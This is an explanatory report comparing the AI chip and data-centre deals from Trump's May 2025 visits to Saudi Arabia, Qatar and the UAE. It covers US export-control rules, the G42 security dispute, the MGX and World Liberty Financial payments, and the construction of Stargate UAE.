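# The AI deals of Trump's May 2025 Gulf trip: the UAE and Qatar compared with Saudi Arabia

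## The chip export rules and the agreements signed in Riyadh and Doha

President Donald Trump visited Riyadh on 13 May 2025, Doha on 14 May and Abu Dhabi on 15 May, and announced commercial deals in each. The AI deals in Riyadh were company plans to fill data centres with American chips. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments signed an AI agreement and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus. The deals in Doha covered aircraft, weapons and engineering, and Qatar had no AI chip deal until November 2026.

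The White House announced $600 billion for Saudi Arabia, $1.2 trillion for Qatar and $200 billion for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) combines these figures into a trip total of over $2 trillion. That total has no clear unit, because the Saudi figure was a commitment to invest in the United States, the Qatari one an "economic exchange" and the Emirati one a set of commercial deals. Qatar accounts for more than half of the total, but the White House itemised a smaller share of the Qatari figure than of the other two.

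### Why Gulf buyers needed American permission

Large AI models run on specialised processors. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and its main rival, AMD, is also American. The US government can therefore restrict who buys them abroad. It does this by requiring an export licence, which is permission from the Commerce Department to ship a controlled product to a given foreign buyer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

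The controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted Chinese access to the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, citing China's military modernisation. They reached the Gulf in 2023. That August, Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing, reported in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips*, that the government now required licences for some of its A100 and H100 chips bound for "some countries in the Middle East", which Nvidia did not name.

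The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the requirement general on 17 October 2023, in the package described in its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists all six Gulf monarchies among the newly covered countries: Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. The worry was diversion, in which a party the US has barred, above all in China, obtains the chips or uses their computing power remotely. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, uses the UAE as its example of a country in the higher-risk groups.

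On paper, this was a fairly mild regime. BIS would presume denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, but approval for the additional countries. In practice, buyers seem to have faced stricter treatment. A Dow Jones report, Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), describes major exports to the Gulf as prohibited before 2025, which overstates the law but probably not the experience of applying. One known exception came in 2024, when the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, the security conditions required G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company involved, to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms.

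In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced this case-by-case approach with a worldwide system, the AI diffusion rule. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, exporting an advanced AI chip to any country would require a licence unless an exception applied. Eighteen favoured partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, got easy terms, but no Gulf state was among them. For most other countries, BIS would presume approval up to a national allowance and denial beyond it.

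BIS set the allowance in "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each country got 790 million units for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allowance came to 50,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the same figure and adds that a country could double it by signing an agreement with Washington.

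Individual companies could get around the cap. A Gulf firm that passed a BIS security review could get its own allowance, which started at 633 million units (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to just over 5 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. American cloud companies could also apply to build above the national caps if they kept 75 percent of their AI computing power in the favoured countries, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The law firm attributes the rule partly to Chinese evasion of the controls and partly to Saudi and Emirati demand for chips.

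The rule never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, the day of Trump's Abu Dhabi stop. On 13 May, while Trump was in Riyadh, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), promised a formal repeal and a later replacement. Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft had lobbied for the repeal. They argued, according to PBS's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*, that countries with a cap on American chips would turn to Chinese ones. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, made the case for looser chip limits in Saudi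 Arabia that same week.

After the United States dropped the diffusion rule, large chip shipments to Riyadh, Doha or Abu Dhabi still needed a license from BIS under the 2023 requirement. But the rule's national allowance, the only published limit beyond which a Gulf country could expect a refusal, was gone. Quantities now had to be negotiated with each government separately.

The diffusion rule's legal status stayed unsettled for a year and a half, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, decided that the non-enforcement order was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule remained in force, though it was not being enforced. BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion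 Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repealing rule took effect on 19 November and restored the earlier licence requirement for the country groups that had brought the Gulf states under it in 2023. The new rule also requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Washington had already upgraded the UAE's export status in the summer of 2026 (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*).

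### Riyadh, 13 May

Announcements of AI data centres, including the Saudi ones, usually give their size in units of electric power. Power is the first constraint a builder meets and the hardest to change, because a site's grid connection and cooling limit how many chips it can run. It is also a steadier measure than the number of chips, since each generation of chips computes more than the last and tends to draw more electricity. A GB300, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the Gulf deals, needs roughly two kilowatts once its share of servers, networking and cooling is included, so a 500-megawatt site could hold about 250,000 of them. A one-gigawatt site could hold twice as many and would need about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site's planned capacity describes its land and electricity, but does not include permission to import chips.

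The evidence for what Saudi Arabia agreed to comes from a White House list, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, and from announcements the companies made the same day. Most of those announcements involve Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and launched that week. NVIDIA (2025), AMD (2025), Amazon's cloud division and the chip designer Qualcomm each outlined a partnership with it.

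| Parties | Announced size | Location | Kind of commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company | $20 billion | United States | Plan | White House |
| Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD, Uber | $80 billion | Both countries | Pledge | White House |
| Humain and Nvidia | 18,000 GB300s first; several hundred thousand chips and up to 500 megawatts over five years | Saudi Arabia | First phase close to an order; the rest a projection | NVIDIA |
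| Saudi Data & AI Authority and Nvidia | Up to 5,000 Blackwell chips | Saudi Arabia | Plan | NVIDIA |
| Humain and AMD | 500 megawatts, up to $10 billion, over five years | Saudi Arabia to the United States | Agreement to invest jointly | AMD |
| Humain and Amazon | More than $5 billion | Saudi Arabia | Plan | Companies' announcement |
| Humain and Qualcomm | No sum | Saudi Arabia | Memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent | Companies' announcement |

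The 18,000 GB300s are the firmest item here because both the product and the number are specified. Nvidia called them a "first phase of deployment" but gave neither a price nor a delivery date. At two kilowatts a chip, they would draw about 36 megawatts, or about 7 percent of the headline figure of 500 megawatts. Nvidia qualified the other 93 percent with the words "projected" and "up to", and added the usual notice that such statements do not guarantee future performance.

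AMD's release opens by saying that the two companies "will invest up to $10B to deploy 500 megawatts", but the cautionary statement at the end refers only to "expected plans to deploy up to 500 megawatts". AMD also listed export rules and licensing requirements among the risks to the plan, while Nvidia left that risk to its regulatory filings. AMD's sites would stretch from Saudi Arabia to the United States, so its 500 megawatts should not be added to Nvidia's to give a Saudi total of one gigawatt.

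The two White House items are even less specific. DataVolt was "moving forward with plans" to send $20 billion from Saudi Arabia to data centres in America. The $80 billion has no breakdown by company or country, and it may include DataVolt's $20 billion, since DataVolt appears in both items. The $80 billion is also not strictly an AI figure. The White House said it was for "cutting-edge transformative technologies", which could include much besides data centres, and Uber is one of the six firms.

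Neither Humain nor Nvidia appears on the White House list. The priced items on it total about $283 billion, less than half of the $600 billion headline figure, and arms sales of nearly $142 billion make up half of the priced total. The White House presented the list as a selection, so the remaining deals may exist, but it did not publish them.

Nobody announced an export licence in Riyadh, though Humain's plans depended on BIS approval. Under the diffusion rule, its several hundred thousand GB300s, each equivalent to several H100s, would have exceeded the national allowance many times over and the 2027 company allowance as well. With that rule gone, there was no published limit, but no published approval either. The first large approval for Saudi Arabia came later in 2025, and by then the plan had begun to change. In November, Humain and Nvidia raised it to as many as 600,000 chips over three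 years, but the new total included sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

### Doha, 14 May

Qatar's agreements had the largest headline figure of the trip but involved the least AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $1.2 Trillion Economic Commitment in Qatar* (2025) lists no AI chips or data centres. The closest item is a joint venture between Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and Qatar's Al Rabban Capital, in which Qatar would invest up to $1 billion in quantum technology and training. The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum Lands Up to $1 Billion Quantum Deal* (2025) called it possibly the largest single deal in the quantum industry to that point. Quantum computers do not train or run today's AI models, so a country that wants AI computing power cannot use them in place of Nvidia's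 chips.

Two sums were in circulation in Doha. The smaller, $243.5 billion, is what the White House called economic deals, and its parts add up exactly:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Up to 210 Boeing aircraft with GE engines for Qatar Airways | 96 |
| Parsons, 30 engineering projects | up to 97 |
| Possible defence investments, including Al Udeid Air Base | over 38 |
| McDermott, seven energy projects | 8.5 |
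| General Atomics drones | nearly 2 |
| Raytheon counter-drone systems | 1 |
| Quantinuum joint venture | up to 1 |

The total adds up only if every "up to" figure is counted in full. The $38 billion for defence comes from a statement of intent about "potential investments". Parsons had already won its 30 projects and McDermott's seven were already active, so the $105.5 billion counted for them seems to be existing business. Only the aircraft order and about $3 billion of drones and drone defences are both new and reasonably firm.

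The $1.2 trillion figure for Qatar is best read as a political target. Trump signed an agreement "to generate an economic exchange worth at least" that much, but the White House did not say over what period or what would count toward it. Trade between the two countries came to $5.64 billion in 2024, and at that rate it would take more than two hundred years to reach the total.

### Qatar's later entry into AI

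Qatar's own AI company, Qai, appeared seven months after the visit as a subsidiary of the country's sovereign wealth fund. On 9 December 2025 it announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield (2025) to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and in "select international markets". The plan included a large computing centre in Qatar, but the partners did not give its capacity in megawatts or its number of chips. On 4 October 2026 Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported that Qai was installing AI processors with MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre operator. A month later the Brookfield venture joined a project in northern England, where it is to supply capital for a data centre of more than one gigawatt at the Drax power station, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026).

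The agreements signed in Doha included no chip deal, but one followed on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Qai may receive up to 100,000 of them. The other 200,000, two thirds of the total, are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The terms cover physical and remote access to the chips and include know-your-customer checks on who is renting the computing power and for what purpose. BIS is to monitor compliance.

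The diffusion rule would have given Qatar a basic allowance of 50,000 H100s through 2027. The new ceiling of 300,000 is six times that number before any adjustment for faster chips. Morningstar compared it with the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for each of Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025. That comparison somewhat overstates Qatar's position, because the 300,000 is a limit on what Commerce has agreed to permit over two years, and the department did not announce how many chips it had licensed so far or when the first would ship.

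## The US-UAE government agreement and the 5-gigawatt campus

The two governments signed the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in Abu Dhabi, and the planned campus is its first project. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Saudi Arabia still had no equivalent in October 2025.

### What the two governments published

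The public record of the agreement is a few pages long and consists of three documents. Two date from 15 May 2025: the US Department of Commerce's press release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and a White House fact sheet. The third is a four-paragraph text, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which the US Department of Commerce posted and the UAE Embassy also posted on 16 May.

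| Subject | Published term | Left open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A 1-gigawatt data centre within a 5-gigawatt campus of 10 square miles | Completion dates | US Department of Commerce |
| Construction and operation | G42 builds; several US companies help to operate | Which companies, and how they share control with G42 | US Department of Commerce |
| Access | Computing reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers | Who approves a provider, and by what test | US Department of Commerce |
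| Know-your-customer checks | The governments will "work together to enhance" them | The checks themselves | US Department of Commerce |
| Security rules | The UAE will bring its national security regulations closer to American ones | Which regulations, and by when | White House |
| Investment in America | The UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE" | Deadline, yardstick and penalty | White House |
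| Emirati funds | The governments will make it easier for them to invest in the US | The new procedure | US Department of Commerce |
| Oversight | A working group within 30 days | Its members and powers | US Department of Commerce |

The access clause reserves the computing for American cloud providers, but they rent their machines to others, so the final users need not be American. The Commerce Department advertised the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Who may use the chips therefore depends on the customer checks, which the governments had not yet written. The operating clause is also unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies "will operate the data centers", but his department said that G42 would build the campus and that it would be "operated in partnership with several US companies", which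 could leave G42 a role in running it.

The Emirati state news agency's version of the release, *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (UAE Embassy, 2025), keeps the access clause but omits the customer checks, the promise to prevent diversion and Lutnick's sentence about "strong security guarantees". The agency probably made these cuts for a home audience, since the UAE published the joint text the next day with its reference to "robust US security standards" intact.

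The matching-investment clause is potentially the most expensive term. If G42 built all 5 gigawatts, the UAE would have to build or finance at least another 5 gigawatts in the United States. In May 2025 G42 had only a 10-megawatt site in Texas and a 70-megawatt one in New York State, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. But the clause binds the UAE rather than G42, so a sovereign fund's stake in someone else's American data centre could presumably count.

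Washington seems to have made chip exports conditional on the UAE meeting the clause, although no published text links the two. Anonymous sources in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first Nvidia licences under the agreement after the UAE had made concrete plans for reciprocal investment in the US. In July 2026, when the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence, BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments".

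The governments had 30 days to set up the working group, until mid-June 2025. It held its first meeting on 26 March 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). The governments may have set the group up on time and not convened it until then. At the meeting, the American side promised the UAE continued access to AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

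None of these documents specifies the number or type of chips, the licence terms or the consequences of a breach. The joint text refers to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them. BIS has since described the framework as "signed in May 2025", so a signed document presumably exists, but neither government appears to have published it.

### The reported quota

The best-known figure attached to the agreement, 500,000 chips a year, comes from press reports of a draft. On 13 May, two days before the signing, Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the draft would let the UAE import that many of the most advanced chips each year to 2027. One fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. A day later, Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions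 of Nvidia AI chips*, published by Reuters, matched this account and added that the arrangement might last until 2030.

Both stories rest on anonymous sources, and both warned that the terms could change. One of Reuters' two sources said that opposition within the US government had grown over the previous day. A source also told Reuters that a working group would later settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip. The draft also had a stricter matching clause, which required G42 itself to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE.

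If the quota had applied in full to every calendar year, the totals would have been:

| Recipient | Per year | 2025 to 2027 | 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| US companies | 400,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Total | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 3 million |

These totals are similar in scale to the campus's capacity. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, quoted by The National (2025), estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The quota to 2027 would have filled about three fifths of that capacity, and the quota to 2030 would have exceeded it, though the draft covered the whole country and not just the campus. Bloomberg's sources put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what G42 could have bought under the AI diffusion rule. That is consistent with the rule's 2027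 allowance of about 320,000 H100s for a single approved company.

Many later accounts presented the draft as settled. The Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that the two countries had "announced" plans for the UAE to buy 500,000 chips a year. Patel and colleagues went further and described a "guaranteed import quota" for G42, although they wrote in the next sentence that G42 would keep only 20 percent.

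Under the draft, G42 would have received only a fifth of the reported 500,000 chips, and American companies would have operated the rest. G42 is building the campus and might house much of the American companies' hardware, but it need not own or control that hardware. Microsoft already runs its Azure cloud inside G42 data centres under American licence conditions, as Chavez describes, and the draft would have extended a similar arrangement to the American companies' share. The distinction matters for security because an American cloud company answers directly to US regulators, while G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The separation is incomplete, however, since American companies can rent G42's chips and Emirati customers can rent chips from American companies.

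### The security dispute

Much of the opposition came from G42's history with China. The company had worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company under US sanctions, and under President Biden it agreed to divest so that Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it. Chavez records that G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies and began screening business partners against US government lists. Some Pentagon officials still doubted the break would be complete, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

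The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* argues this more forcefully. It cites press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another Abu Dhabi investment firm, which would make the divestment partly one in name only. It also cites an October 2025 Financial Times report in which Biden-era intelligence officials claimed that technology from G42 had helped China improve its missiles. The Democrats include no reply from the company. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying more generally that the company spent over two years building "a solid track record" with its American partners.

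The removal of the Huawei equipment is good evidence that American pressure works on G42, but weaker evidence of what the company would do without that pressure. The binding part of the settlement is an assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42, with financial penalties and arbitration in London, but it appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase.

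Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any deal went ahead. Two weeks after the signing, the UAE's ambassador in Washington responded by promising a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which approved Emirati organisations would accept regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). These would be the right kind of guardrails, but outsiders could not verify them because the UAE did not publish the protocols. Five months later, Chavez still listed the detailed security conditions and their enforcement as unresolved.

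By early 2026 G42 was piloting a "common operating picture". The system uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and lets American officials see in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised it and also called it voluntary. The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is helping to write standards for its own purchases. If the system works as described, it would address Moolenaar's concerns better than any promise made in 2025. But G42 could withdraw from a voluntary scheme, and Helberg was speaking of the clusters that G42 owns and uses, so the American companies' larger share would need its own checks.

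David Sacks, who led the talks for the White House, thought the problem of chip diversion was easy to solve. An inspector could visit a data centre and "count the server racks to make sure the chips are still there", he said in a Bloomberg interview that Patel and colleagues quote. This is a reasonable check against smuggling, because a large AI cluster is a fixed installation and hundreds of missing racks would be hard to hide. Patel and colleagues also favour unannounced inspections, because someone with physical access to a chip can fake the location data it sends to Nvidia. Inspectors would have to open the racks as well as count them, since the chips could be removed and the racks left in place.

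A Chinese company can use a chip without moving it by renting time on it through the cloud, either from China or through a front company elsewhere. Inspectors checking that the chips are still in place would not detect this. Hawkins and colleagues reported that such remote access was a main worry of China hawks in Washington, and it was unclear in May 2025 whether the administration would forbid the training of Chinese models on Emirati chips. Know-your-customer checks are the standard remedy, but they fail when the customer lies convincingly. Patel and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips on orders placed by another company, Sophgo.

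The United States had limited remote use through conditions on export licences. When it dropped the licence requirement for G42 in July 2026, those limits ended too, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argued.

Counting racks does not help prevent the theft of model weights either. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. They can cost billions of dollars to produce but take up only a few terabytes, so a thief could send them over a network or carry them out on a drive. Patel and colleagues recommend combining protection against hacking, hardware that isolates the weights and limits how fast data can leave, guarded and monitored buildings, and background checks on staff. They regard the risk as manageable if the UAE adopts all of these measures. American laboratories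 face the same thieves at home, so the added danger abroad comes mainly from the staff, the building and the host government.

Some critics would object even to a perfectly guarded campus, because they doubt that so much advanced computing should be outside the United States. In favour of the campus, Patel and colleagues argue that American grids are running short of power for new data centres, while the Gulf has cheap energy and investors willing to wait for returns. They also argue that a region whose data centres use American chips will stay with American suppliers. Sacks said that export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. He also warned that China was catching up fast and would seek the same partners. That argument was weak in 2025, because Patel and colleagues themselves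 say Huawei could not yet make enough AI chips to export them.

But a host country gains leverage over whatever it hosts. Reuters judged that the draft quota alone would have helped make the Gulf a third centre of AI computing after the United States and China, and some US officials disliked the idea of giving that position to states with poor human-rights records. The matching clause partly addresses this concern, because it is meant to keep American capacity growing at least as fast as Emirati capacity.

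It does nothing about physical danger. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Amazon's servers in both countries were offline from early March into July, according to Just Security. Just Security also estimates that a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in non-computer construction costs and war insurance would together push the returns on an Emirati data centre below those on an American one. The UAE has since begun to revise the campus plan, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

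### MGX and World Liberty Financial

A separate dispute concerns money that went from Abu Dhabi to a company partly owned by the Trump family. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency firm that Trump and his sons launched in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. It issues USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token meant to be worth one dollar. In May 2025, about two weeks before the Abu Dhabi visit, the company announced that the Emirati fund MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. MGX is state-backed, and the Senate Banking Democrats describe it as owned and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman.

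World Liberty stood to earn a lot from the choice of currency. A stablecoin's issuer holds dollars to back its tokens and keeps the interest until holders redeem them. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. Bloomberg, as cited by the Senate Banking Democrats, calculated that a 4 percent yield would bring in $80 million a year, with the Trump family entitled to about $30 million of it.

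In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a larger payment. Four days before Trump's inauguration, it said, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. The Binance payment was public from the start, but the stake is known mainly from the Journal's reporting.

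Critics infer that the payments bought policy. The Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions that favoured the UAE, including the end of the diffusion rule and the chip approvals, and say these "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. In July 2026, when the new export rule provided for favourable review of licence applications involving MGX, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the decision "corrupt" and demanded that Lutnick testify. MGX benefited less than G42, however. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that MGX is not among the companies that can receive chips without a licence.

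The list shows a sequence of events, and some of its items are weak evidence of influence. The diffusion rule ended for every country, and in November 2025 Washington approved as many chips for Saudi Arabia as for the UAE. The July 2026 upgrade is stronger evidence, because Saudi Arabia did not get one. But a CNBC report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule itself that the World Liberty dealings had influenced the Commerce Department.

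The administration has generally answered questions about the Trump family's cryptocurrency business by saying that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there is no conflict of interest. Commerce gave military reasons for the July upgrade, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for the United States in the war with Iran. In public, the UAE argues for the chips by citing its security record and its $1.4 trillion investment pledge, and its embassy's accounts of the partnership do not mention World Liberty.

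## Stargate UAE, the data centre with OpenAI and Nvidia

On 22 May 2025, a week after Trump's stop in Abu Dhabi, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that would be the first part of the campus. They promised its first 200 megawatts for 2026. The two buildings for that capacity were complete by 8 December 2026, but neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced that the computers are running or which chips they use. The rest of the campus may differ considerably from the plan, because Iran has attacked data centres in the UAE and named this one as a target.

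### The partners and the two-way investment

According to the partners' joint statement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies GB300 systems. Cisco supplies the network and "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device at each connection, including those already inside the network. The Japanese investment company SoftBank is also a partner, but the statement does not specify its role.

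The statement does not specify who pays for what. G42 was to fund the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The chips usually cost more than the buildings, and their ownership is less certain. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, lists G42 as their likely owner and OpenAI as their user. That would make the reported quota's division between G42 and American companies less clear, because American operators would be running Emirati-owned chips.

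OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described "dual investments": the cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati money for Stargate's data centres in the United States. It gave no sum for the American investment and did not repeat the governments' matching clause.

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, three of the six partners in Stargate UAE, are also partners in the American Stargate joint venture. They could therefore gain both from a large new site in the Gulf and from Emirati capital for their American sites. This may explain SoftBank's involvement better than any work it does in Abu Dhabi.

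The deal was also the first under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with Washington. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in the programme's first phase. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the Abu Dhabi platform would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models. The data can stay in the UAE, but the country's AI sovereignty is limited because American companies run the machines and supply the models, and the US government can restrict chip supplies.

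OpenAI has since cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the name from newer projects, according to a Bloomberg report in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase too. OpenAI's part in the project may not have changed, and the company signed several new agreements in Abu Dhabi two months later.

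### The promise of ChatGPT nationwide

OpenAI announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Many people took this to mean that all residents would get a paid subscription for free. In an account typical of the early coverage, IEEE ComSoc wrote that OpenAI had promised that "an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be available for free nationwide".

OpenAI's published announcement contains no such offer. It explains the phrase as giving people across the country "the ability to access OpenAI's technology", and does not mention a price, a subscription or an enhanced version. The joint statement does not mention ChatGPT. Someone at OpenAI may have told reporters more than the company published, but someone would have had to pay for a national subscription, and no partner offered to.

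The promise added little if read literally, because people in the UAE could already use the free version of ChatGPT. In practice, OpenAI has worked through institutions. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements OpenAI signed on 2 November 2026. Under one, its models help Abu Dhabi officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports, while officials make the final decisions. Under another, the sovereign investor Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, is meant to bring the models to government, businesses and schools. Residents would mostly come across these services at work, in class or when applying for a permit.

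### Two finished buildings

Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. A satellite image from 16 November shows two partly built halls. In December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Builders had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 megawatts.

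The completion date slipped by about three months. The partners had promised only "2026", but in December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, narrowed that to the third quarter. By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the target as the end of the year, and in September G42's data-centre company, Khazna, said it was aiming for the fourth quarter. The delay is small for a construction site in a country under missile attack, and the new date is still within 2026, as first promised. The UAE Embassy gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, but the companies have consistently said 200.

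*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings were complete. This is good evidence that the buildings exist, but they may not be running yet. After a hall is finished, engineers still have to install the chips, connect them to power, cooling and each other, and test the whole system. As late as 26 October, G42 had said only that operations would start in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

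Epoch AI still listed the site at zero megawatts on 18 November. That figure was weak evidence of the site's condition at the time, because the latest satellite image on the page was a year old. The group expected both buildings to be operating by December, based partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings had looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster.

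The announced chip is Nvidia's GB300. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a company press release, gives a figure of roughly 100,000 chips for the first 200 megawatts. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Nvidia delivered that many to these buildings. OpenAI's service for Abu Dhabi's permit checks runs on chips inside the UAE, as Stanciuc notes, but those chips could be in any of the country's data centres.

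Cost estimates vary widely, probably because they count different things. Reuters put the full gigawatt at $30 billion in the September report carried by The Straits Times. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. The press release in IT Business Net attributes an estimate of up to $10 billion to the partners. On Epoch AI's estimate, that would pay for little more than the first two buildings and their chips, so the $10 billion either leaves out most of the hardware or is wrong.

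The other 800 megawatts are much less certain. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate for completion is January 2028, but its latest image shows no clear sign of a third building. The estimate assumes that construction of eight more 100-megawatt halls began at staggered intervals after the image was taken. The later halls would probably hold newer chips, since Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will provide eight times the computing power of the first 200 megawatts with five times the electricity.

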